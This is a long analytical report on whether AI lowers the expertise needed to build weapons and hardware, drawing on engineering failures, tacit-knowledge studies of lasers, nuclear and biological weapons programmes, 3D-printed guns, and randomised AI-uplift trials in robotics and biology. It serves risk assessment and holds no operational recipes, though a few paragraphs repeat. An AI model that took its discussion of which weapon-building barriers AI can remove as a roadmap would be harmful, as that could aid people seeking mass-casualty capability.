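Engineers made the same kind of mistake with computer analysis long before AI agents, in structures whose failure could have killed thousands of people. The roof of the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, was a steel frame of about 90 by 110 metres. Martin and Delatte (2001) recount in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* that its engineers proposed the unusual design to save money and relied on an extensive computer analysis to show that it was safe.

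Inspectors first warned the engineers while the roof frame was still on the ground, after finding that it sagged more than expected, but the engineers took no action, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020). Once builders had lifted the frame into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer analysis had predicted. Members of the public complained that they could see the roof sagging. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* describes how the designers defended their work again when the city raised the matter.

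The roof of the Hartford Civic Center arena collapsed early on 18 January 1978 under about half the snow load it was supposed to carry. The arena was empty, but more than 5,000 people had been watching basketball there six hours earlier. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* explains that the frame's cross-shaped bars bent and twisted more easily than tubes would have, and that nothing along the edges stopped them from bowing sideways. Investigators concluded that the structure had essentially begun to fail as soon as it was complete.

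Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform designed to stand on a hollow concrete base. On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to test it when a wall cracked and water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and was destroyed, at a total cost of about $700 million, but nobody died. The engineers had used finite-element analysis, but the elements in their model were too coarse and distorted where the walls met, so the software underestimated the shear stress there by about 47%. The true stress was nearly twice what the engineers had designed for, so the walls were too thin, and some of the steel reinforcement was also badly arranged.

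Both failures involved qualified people, ordinary software and an error of roughly a factor of two. A novice would have been at least as likely to accept the computer's answer. At Hartford, though, noticing the problem took little expertise, since inspectors measured the roof's sag and passers-by could see it. The engineers' confidence in their model seems to have been the greater obstacle, and a less confident amateur might have paid more attention. Understanding why the roof sagged and redesigning it would still have required an engineer.

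These examples also come from a field with very high standards, where an arena roof has to hold every day for decades. Someone building a crude weapon might accept a device that often fails, and would then need to do less checking, although failures would still waste scarce materials and could injure the builder.

### Whether AI can do the checking

A novice who cannot find errors could ask an AI to look for them. One of Ma and colleagues' participants had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent to confirm that it had met every requirement. Both submitted complete work that still contained the circular flaw. The AI model that helped with grading also sometimes missed the flaw, and human graders corrected its mistakes.

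Extra reviewers help a lot if they make different mistakes from the designer. Suppose 20 designs in 100 contain a serious error and an AI reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving 4. If half of those 20 errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it misses all 10 of them and catches 80% of the rest, so 12 bad designs get through. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the number below 10. A better model, or a question about the specific flaw, might remove the shared misunderstanding, but a novice may not know what to ask.

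Checks against something outside the AI are less prone to this weakness. The e-textile designers had measurements from a moving shoulder, and chip agents can compare a processor with a trusted reference program. *TailorCoPilot* rejects any pattern with an open outline or mismatched seams, whoever drew it. For faults like these, the user needs hardly any expertise, so the premise that people without training can manage the errors is well supported.

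Simulators are more limited because someone has to enter a description of the real situation. If that description treats the edges of a roof as braced, the roof will pass even when its real edges are not braced. After the Sleipner accident, a more careful computer analysis predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65 metres. So software could have revealed the error in advance if somebody had set up the right analysis. AI agents can often set up such analyses, though not always correctly, as Starostina and colleagues' test on a simple bar showed.

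The premise about errors is therefore strongest for products with a cheap, decisive test and weakest for those where a fault appears only in the finished object under full load. Much hardware is in between. A builder can test a sensor or a motor on a bench, but may learn only at the end whether the parts work together. Adjacent specialists have an advantage at that point because they usually know at least some of what could go wrong.

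### Where future experts will come from

If experts are still needed to check AI's work, companies have to keep training new ones. People often learn a trade by doing its simpler tasks beside someone more experienced, as junior drafters once did by tracing. Olga Pirog, who led IG's work on AI when the writing experiment took place, warned in Harvard Business Review that companies which hire only experts to edit AI output will destroy the path to becoming an expert.

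Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, turns this worry into an economic model. Novices do routine work for experts, and in return they observe how the experts handle problems. If machines take over some of that work, novices meet fewer experts and learn less from them. Firms automate too much because they get the savings, while the cost falls on later generations. The model gives the loss of annual economic growth, in percentage points, as

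100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)]

Here *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over. Ide sets *g*, the growth rate beforehand, at 2%; *x*, the share of growth that comes from passing on know-how, at 65%; θ, a measure of how much experts differ in know-how, at 0.5; and *T*, the number of years people spend as novices and then again as experts, at 20. If AI takes over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. At 30%, it falls by about 0.35 points, and by 2100 output is 14% lower than it would have been without AI, despite an initial 7% boost.

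Ide presents these figures as an illustration. They are based on the assumption that AI only replaces junior workers and never helps them learn, and they leave out any contribution AI makes to new ideas. There is some evidence that AI is replacing junior workers. Ide cites research which found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13%, while employment of their older colleagues held steady or grew. Other factors, including a general slowdown in hiring, could have contributed to the fall.

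Evidence on whether people learn from AI help is mixed. When the customer-support assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study broke down, staff who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had learned something that lasted. But one designer in Ma and colleagues' study spent a half-hour session asking the agent good questions about the method and could not recall the details afterwards. Half an hour is too short to learn a new field, but the case suggests that getting an explanation is not the same as being trained.

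A shortage of future experts would leave fewer people able to build an advanced weapon without AI, but also fewer able to recognise a dangerous project or find the faults in what AI designs for non-experts.

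## How much of weapons engineering can be learned from documents

People had good written plans for weapons long before AI, because spies stole them, governments handed them over or enthusiasts posted them online. The argument that AI widens access assumes that a lack of expertise stops many would-be builders and that AI supplies the kind they lack. How far earlier builders got with written plans tests both assumptions. Evidence for the first can also count against the second. If groups with good plans failed because they lacked skills that no document contains, then expertise was a barrier, but more text from an AI would not remove it.

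### Three kinds of know-how

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines* as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy without meeting each other. Writers on weapons use "tacit knowledge" to mean at least three different things.

Some know-how could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to record or because the people who have it never noticed that they were doing anything special. The Oklahoma team's discovery that its rain-gauge funnel needed a thicker wall was knowledge of this kind until somebody recorded it, which took only one sentence.

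Other know-how is physical skill. Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they do it, and a full explanation would not keep a beginner upright. Collins and Evans call this somatic, or embodied, tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, and they include the skill of building and handling experimental equipment.

Know-how can also be spread across an organisation. No single person knows how to make an aircraft engine, but a firm can make one because its machinists, buyers and test engineers each know their own part of the job and whom to ask about the rest. A new firm that hired one good person for each role would still have to develop those working relationships.

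### The laser that nobody built from the literature alone

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and then at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

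For his 1974 paper "The TEA Set", Harry Collins interviewed scientists at laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded with written sources alone, though several had tried. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. One British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

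Visits often failed as well, because the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that a conversation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

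"The TEA Set", by Harry Collins, is the classic study of tacit knowledge, but much of what its laser builders lacked could have been written down, sometimes in a sentence as short as "The shape doesn't have to be exact". Scientists also withheld information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and another scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. Later articles gave much more detail. One included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first phoned its authors to check the tolerances.

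Collins did not claim that building the laser from documents was impossible. A British and a French laboratory had come within about six months of inventing an advanced version independently. But all these builders were scientists with laboratories, so the study is better evidence about specialists in related fields than about novices, who would presumably have found it even harder.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

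The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 journal article, which *Knowing Machines* reprints as a chapter. They were arguing against the common view that disarmament can never be permanent because the knowledge will always exist. Their argument has four steps:

1. Designing and making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics.
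2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person and through practice, so documents cannot fully preserve it.
3. Skills decay if nobody practises them, and die out if no new generation learns them.
4. After a long enough gap, perhaps two generations, people with all the old documents would therefore have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it.

The evidence that weapons engineering requires tacit knowledge begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Many physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had the nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. This growth shows that understanding the physics was a small part of the job, but it is weaker evidence for the need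 for tacit knowledge, because the laboratory wrote down much of what it discovered.

Later programmes are a better test of whether documents are enough. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project. But the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry to produce the nuclear material, in a country ruined by war, so nobody can tell how much of the four years went on relearning skills.

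A case within the United States avoids some of that difficulty. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), describes the second weapons laboratory, which the government opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were deliberately trying something new, though, so their failure is better evidence of the difficulty of creating a design than of copying one.

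MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had some of the world's most powerful computers and programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. They considered a prediction of a weapon's power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured result. Dennis reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, and that the United States had only around 50 capable designers at the height of the Cold War.

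People who rely on a design assistant may trust it too much if they have no test results to compare with its predictions. This happened at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, even though experts had written the programs they used. The United States stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958, and several interviewees recalled that confidence in the computer predictions grew during this time, especially as experienced staff left. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated one effect, which cast doubt on many existing weapons.

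Designers have an obvious interest in saying that their own judgement is irreplaceable. They were also talking about advanced weapons that must work reliably for decades, which are much harder to build than one crude device. MacKenzie accepts three limits to the argument: later builders would know that the task is possible, they could draw on related skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional arms, and nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon, although as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried one.

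Despite those limits, the first two steps hold up reasonably well, but the conclusion is weaker. No country has stopped for two generations and started again, so the claim about reinvention remains a projection. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) makes a milder claim, that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one of several things that would make disarmament harder to reverse. Dennis's conclusion is also milder and fits the record better: a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early, but probably does not stop a determined state.

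### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, Livermore tested how much of a nuclear bomb design an outsider could work out from public sources. The "Nth country" in the project's name was whichever state might next get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the laboratory gave the task to two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

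The rules kept out nearly all tacit knowledge from experienced designers. The three could read only unclassified literature and use unclassified computing. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions wouldn't give them hints. After three years, some of it part-time, they had a detailed design on paper. A veteran designer later told Dobson that it would have produced an explosion on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb.

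According to the Nuclear Museum, two Livermore scientists wrote that the laboratory's calculations, made with programs the team did not have, differed from the team's results. Censors have removed most of their critique, so outsiders can't tell how serious the differences were.

The experiment is strong evidence that written sources were enough for the design stage, at least for highly capable physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the project's editor, James Frank, suggested not, because the team ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Its members had learned in graduate school how to judge a calculation and decide what to try next. In the terms used for design assistants, they were adjacent specialists. The experiment shows how far excellent adjacent specialists can get on paper, but it included no novices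 for comparison.

The team also never built anything. Its test was hypothetical, and the project assumed that the country would have factories, laboratories and the necessary material. The report estimated that a plant to produce that material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. Two or three people did the design, so an AI that did their work for free would have saved the country a few years of physicists' time but almost none of the money.

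The result is therefore compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, which concerns making weapons as well as designing them. It does count against any version of the argument in which only a few dozen experts have the knowledge to design one. It also weakens the premise about expertise for nuclear weapons, because the hard part for most countries and groups was getting the material. Selden later thought that terrorists could manage it only if they had great technical skill and a lot of resources.

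### Money and trained staff were not enough

Biological weapons better support the premise that a lack of expertise stops people, because much of the equipment has civilian uses and is easier to get. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, interviewed former staff of the American and Soviet programmes for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The book's main finding, which already appeared in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), is that collecting the right information and experts did not guarantee success.

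In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s with leading civilian scientists. Even with training from weapons scientists at another site, they needed about five years to learn the specialised work. The Americans, who started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades to feel that they knew enough. Skills learned on one organism also helped little with another, and groups that switched to a supposedly easier organism mostly made their problems worse.

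Her work places as much weight on management as on laboratory skill. Lynn Eden summarises the organisational problems in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisations. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning and secrecy led staff to focus on following procedure, and sometimes to fake results. Written protocols were incomplete because people adapted them as they worked and rarely recorded the changes.

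The Soviet programme nevertheless produced very large quantities of biological agents, as Eden also notes. Whether it failed depends on the goal, because a state that wanted a dependable arsenal might be disappointed by a result that would be more than enough for a terrorist group. Scientists' recollections decades later are also a rough measure of how long the learning had to take, since a better-run programme might have been faster.

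Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the most important test case outside government. It had hundreds of millions of dollars and members with science degrees, and the police largely left it alone for several years. Its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. A New Scientist review of *Barriers to Bioweapons*, quoted in Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published*, lists the group among the main programmes that fell well short of their aims.

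Aum's chemical programme got further. It produced a nerve agent that killed about 20 people and injured thousands in attacks in 1994 and 1995, though the group had hoped to kill far more. The two programmes had the same leader and source of money but quite different results. One likely reason is that the head of the chemical work had trained in the branch of chemistry the task required, while the head of the biological work came from a neighbouring branch of biology. One case isn't enough to prove this, because the two tasks also differed in difficulty. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a related degree is enough or that groups like this one always fail.

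Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews also help explain why experts disagree so much. A former Soviet scientist told her that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. She asked him to describe each stage, and at every one he mentioned something else they would have to know, until he concluded that it wasn't so simple. Experts can overlook their own know-how, which is a reason to distrust quick assurances that a task is easy. But a specialist who lists everything that could go wrong may overstate the difficulty by including many requirements that a careless builder could skip, such as the precise electrodes.

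### Firearm files: copying a finished design

Shared firearm files are the clearest evidence that people can sometimes build a weapon without knowing what its designer knew. Many people who print guns from such files could not have designed one. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, put the files for a 3D-printed pistol online. The US State Department had them taken down within days, after about 100,000 downloads. Other designers have since released files for more capable guns, and fighters in Myanmar built some of these guns after the 2021 military coup.

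The files work because they contain most of their designers' know-how. A person who copies a tested design does not have to choose a shape, because the file specifies it and the printer follows the file. Conway's students similarly relied on a factory's rules without knowing how the factory worked. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it.

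Copying still takes some skill. When police in New South Wales printed two of the 2013 pistols to test them, one burst when they fired it. Builders can often recover from a failed gun because the parts are cheap and they learn quickly whether it works, although they may lose a hand if it bursts.

Creating or adapting a design takes more knowledge than copying one, because anyone who changes a part has to know why the designer made it that way. The Soviet Union had a description of a finished bomb but no machine that could build it from the description, and its engineers had to adapt the design to what Soviet industry could make. Most advanced weapons are closer to that case than to a 3D-printed pistol.

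AI adds little to the danger from copying designs, because the files already exist and anyone can print them without AI. It could add more to the danger from adapting designs. The agent that redesigned the stent produced new shapes and tested them in simulation, which people who merely download a file can't do.

### Can tacit knowledge be put into words?

The strongest challenge to the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier create a false sense of security. They break the technical skills that supposedly can't be put into words into smaller abilities, such as choosing between alternatives and finding out why a step failed, and argue that an AI can give useful guidance on each.

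The study's main historical case is the Norwegian extremist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training and worked alone from material he found online. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post on the study, explains that his notes show he needed more than instructions, because he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems and choose between options.

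The case shows that an untrained person can sometimes acquire dangerous know-how without a teacher. Because he practised as well as read, it does not prove that the know-how was in the documents. He is also one success among an unknown number of people who tried. Applying the case to biological weapons means comparing quite different kinds of work, since living material, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, is unusually unpredictable.

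Brent and McKelvey's second line of evidence is a set of conversations with three AI models from 2024. The models gave accurate guidance for a laboratory procedure with a virus, and Brent and McKelvey conclude that AI can already help motivated users develop biological weapons. But that conclusion also requires that a person with no training can carry out the guidance, which the conversations did not test.

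Some evidence suggests that AI models can supply knowledge that newcomers once had to get from colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to an expert assessment, cites a study in which models were better than 94% of the experts tested at finding faults in virology protocols, partly by drawing on knowledge that virologists consider rare. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise argues that language models can substitute for some previously tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but it still describes the effect on real risk as very uncertain, partly because making a weapon also takes materials.

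Part of the dispute is about the definition of tacit knowledge. If it means knowledge that nobody can express, then anything an AI explains was never tacit, and the barrier shrinks with every explanation. For estimates of misuse, it is more useful to ask whether a person can do the task after getting the explanation, because some skills, such as swimming, take practice even with a coach who explains them well.

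### What an AI can pass on

An AI can help through text, by looking at pictures, or by troubleshooting live while somebody works. How much this helps depends on the kind of know-how:

| Know-how | Text | Images and video | Live troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten facts and tricks | Good, if the AI has come across them or can work them out | Useful for spotting a detail the user didn't mention | Very good, because a failure shows which detail matters |
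| Skill of hand and eye | Poor | Fair for judging a result, poor for teaching a movement | Fair, since it shortens practice but doesn't replace it |
| Know-how spread across an organisation | Fair for plans and missing specialities | Little | Fair for coordination, poor for getting people to report failures honestly |

These ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and those for live help are the least certain. The laser builders' experience shows why live help can do more than a document. An adviser can respond when someone gets stuck, while the writer of an article has to anticipate what readers will get wrong. An AI that was told about the trouble with the electrodes might well have suggested trying a rougher shape. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment managed without such help, but they took three years over a job that Livermore had expected to take one.

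An AI can pass on unwritten knowledge only if it has learned it from somewhere. The garment-pattern assistant improved greatly after its makers recorded professionals at work, so people can capture know-how that was never in a textbook. But weapons laboratories classify their records. An AI can still reason from related civilian fields, as the Nth Country team did, though this will probably work better for design than for the quirks of a particular manufacturing process.

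Cameras extend what an AI can judge. Biologists sometimes say that healthy cells look "happy" but have trouble explaining what they mean. A model trained on enough labelled pictures could learn to recognise the difference without anyone describing it. It would help much less with anything the user has to feel, such as how hard to press.

Practice also uses up materials. Suppose that a manual skill normally takes 40 attempts to learn and that good coaching halves this. A student soldering a weather station can make 20 practice joints in an afternoon, but a builder who has enough of a scarce material for only three attempts can't practice enough even with coaching. Robots and contract manufacturers could do the skilled work instead, but a manufacturer might ask what the part is for.

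Organisational know-how is harder to judge, because AI may reduce the need for it. The cell in Yemen that used a coding agent in place of software engineers did not have to recruit or manage any. Four people working with an AI also need less coordination than a programme of 4,000. But people still have to do the physical work, and an AI can't help with a failed test if a frightened technician has reported it as a success.

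The people best placed to benefit are therefore those who already have manual skills and a workshop but lack the unwritten knowledge of a neighbouring field. A novice gets the same explanations but must also learn the manual skills. Controlled trials have begun to measure how much of that skill a beginner can pick up with an AI's help.

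## Experiments on beginners working with AI

Most trials of beginners using AI are in biology, where companies and governments greatly fear misuse. The nearest equivalent in engineering is a one-day contest with robot dogs. All of these experiments are meant to measure uplift, a word people often use loosely.

### What uplift measures

Researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing the groups. If people chose their group, the more motivated ones might pick AI and do better because of their motivation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it does not specify the study's design, the quantity measured, or even whether AI helped or hurt.

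The group without AI should have internet access. Anyone who wants to build something can already use search engines, videos and forums. If the comparison group lacked them, the measured effect of AI would include all the help these sources provide.

Suppose 150 beginners try to build a rain gauge that sends its readings to a computer. Of the 50 who have AI and the internet, 15 succeed (30%), compared with 10 of the 50 who have only the internet (20%) and 1 of the 50 who have neither (2%). AI seems to make success 15 times as likely when the first group is compared with the group that has neither, but the ratio is 1.5, a gain of 10 percentage points, when it is compared with the group that has only the internet.

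With so few people, luck could explain much of that gain. The usual approximation starts with the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(1/15 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50) ≈ 0.36

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.36), or about 2, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 3. The result is therefore consistent with AI making success anywhere from a quarter less likely to three times as likely. With four times as many people and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 1.06 to 2.1, which would be fair evidence that AI helps.

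Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are successes divided by failures, so here they are 15/35 with AI and 10/40 without it, and their ratio is 1.7. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the success rates, so a reader who mistakes it for that ratio will overestimate the effect.

### Robot dogs and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots, into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet. Each had a day to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own program, and finally with nobody steering.

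The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once it had a video link, it wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude, but its driver had to steer by occasional still pictures rather than the live video the other team had. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for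 side projects.

Because the members of each team worked together, the experiment compares only two teams. A single mistake accounts for a good part of the difference between them, and another four people might not have made it. All eight participants also used Claude every day at work. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less used to AI, because they would need time to learn the tool and would not miss it if they had to work without it.

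The participants were new to robotics, but they worked for an AI company and could write software, so they were specialists in a related field rather than beginners. Their success fits the view that AI fills gaps in skilled teams, but it is weak evidence about people who cannot program. The robots were also finished products, and Anthropic acknowledges that controlling existing hardware is different from designing and building new hardware.

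### When the AI no longer needs the beginner

Before the contest, Anthropic tested whether its best model at the time could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck on connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three runs, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task.

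The model still did not fetch the ball. It could place the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People using a handheld controller could fetch the ball after some practice, because they saw it roll off course and corrected the next push. One of Anthropic's researchers, who had more robotics experience than the original eight, wrote a program that made the robot fetch the ball unaided.

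Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried something similar with a drone in Project Pilot. The drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs turned this task into a benchmark, Drone-Bench, with five parts: making a map from video, working out the drone's position on it, flying between rooms, spotting the person, and keeping them in view. Staff who knew AI well but were not full-time roboticists first solved all five parts with the help of coding agents, and their solution set the pass mark.

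Andon Labs tested 15 models working alone in simulation. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 did best. It reached the pass mark on four parts in at least one of ten runs, but on only three on average. When flying the real drone, it followed the person more closely than the staff's program did. But its map was wrong, so it could not get from room to room, and it flew into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway.

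Neither Phase Two nor Drone-Bench compared people with and without AI, so neither measured uplift. They are still relevant to the skill floor, because if an AI can do a task alone, a person only needs to be able to start the AI and tell whether it succeeded. For reading a robot's camera, that takes almost no skill, because anyone can see whether a picture appears. The same task had held up four people from an AI company for a whole morning.

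The expertise needed for the whole job fell much less. Fetching the ball still took somebody with robotics experience, just as tolerance decisions kept newcomers out of the drafter's job in Autor and Thompson's model. But the drone shows why that protection is unreliable. Four of the job's five parts are within reach, so a model that learns to make good maps could suddenly do the entire job. Counting only completed flights would show no progress until then.

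Before the experiment, people had also divided the robot dog's job into tasks, put these in a sensible order and bought a working robot. Someone who wants a new machine has to do equivalent work first, or trust the AI to do it.

When AI lowers the expertise needed for a task, beginners also depend on continued access to the AI. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a randomised trial in which 573 consultants tried data-science tasks outside their own skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group without it, though lower than data scientists. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they answered technical questions no better than the control group. An AI company that closes a user's account may therefore remove most of the ability the user gained from the AI, unless the user can switch to another model.

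### Two biology studies that seem to disagree

Two studies from February 2026 gave beginners similar AI models and got very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave participants problems they could solve at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested participants in a real laboratory, on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The research group Active Site ran the laboratory trial.

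| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57: 10 from fields such as English and film, and 47 with a technical background who could program | 153 with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates |
| Without AI | Internet only | Internet only |
| Tasks | Questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks | Five practical tasks, three of which formed the core |
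| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Models | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks |
| Result without AI | About 5% of answers correct | 5 of 76 people finished the core tasks (6.6%) |
| Result with AI | Over 17% of answers correct | 4 of 77 people finished them (5.2%) |
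| Effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Ratio of rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from 5% to a little over 17%, which makes a correct answer about three and a half times as likely. As a ratio of probabilities, the low end of their interval would be roughly 2.4, so the two studies' intervals overlap slightly. Chance alone could just about explain the disagreement between the studies, but it probably doesn't.

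The age of the models cannot explain the difference between the two studies either, because both used models of the same generation. The models' age is still a reason to doubt what either study implies about today's AI.

#### Hands or bad advice

The results for single tasks don't fit well with the explanation that laboratory work takes manual skill, which an AI cannot pass on in a chat. Keeping cells alive takes clean technique and a practised eye, but 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The people without AI also did much better at this task than the researchers had expected.

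AI did not produce a clear gain in joining pieces of DNA, a task that should have suited it better because participants first had to work out on a computer which pieces to use. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Of the 77 participants with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

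The explanation for what held people back depends on how many had the right plan. If 56 people had it and 12 carried it out, the success rate at the bench was 21%, which suggests that a lack of manual skill was the problem. If only 29 had it, the rate was 41%, and the AI's bad advice was a large part of the problem.

The 41% figure is a best case, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues work at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. SecureBio also took part in the computer study, so it has some stake in the answer, but the notebooks are good evidence of what people used.

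Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. If all 60 people had received a correct plan and 41% had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded at this task instead of 12. Better advice alone might therefore have doubled the number of successes, though this was only one of the three core tasks.

#### The user in the middle

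In the computer study, AI working alone often beat novices working with AI. On one set of questions about practical research, the AI alone scored 60.5% and the novices with AI 42.2%. The novices had presumably asked poor questions, supplied too little information or overruled correct answers. Novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%.

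The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. However, the conditions favored the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 90 minutes.

On a test, a person can match the AI's own score by giving it the whole question. This isn't possible in a laboratory, where the AI has only the information the user gives it in words or pictures. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at keeping cells alive, so telling people to use AI more would probably not have changed much.

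#### How good the internet already was

Uplift from AI also depends on what resources the comparison group has. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a tool, which text does badly. The internet was much less useful in the computer study, where people with only internet access got about one answer in twenty right.

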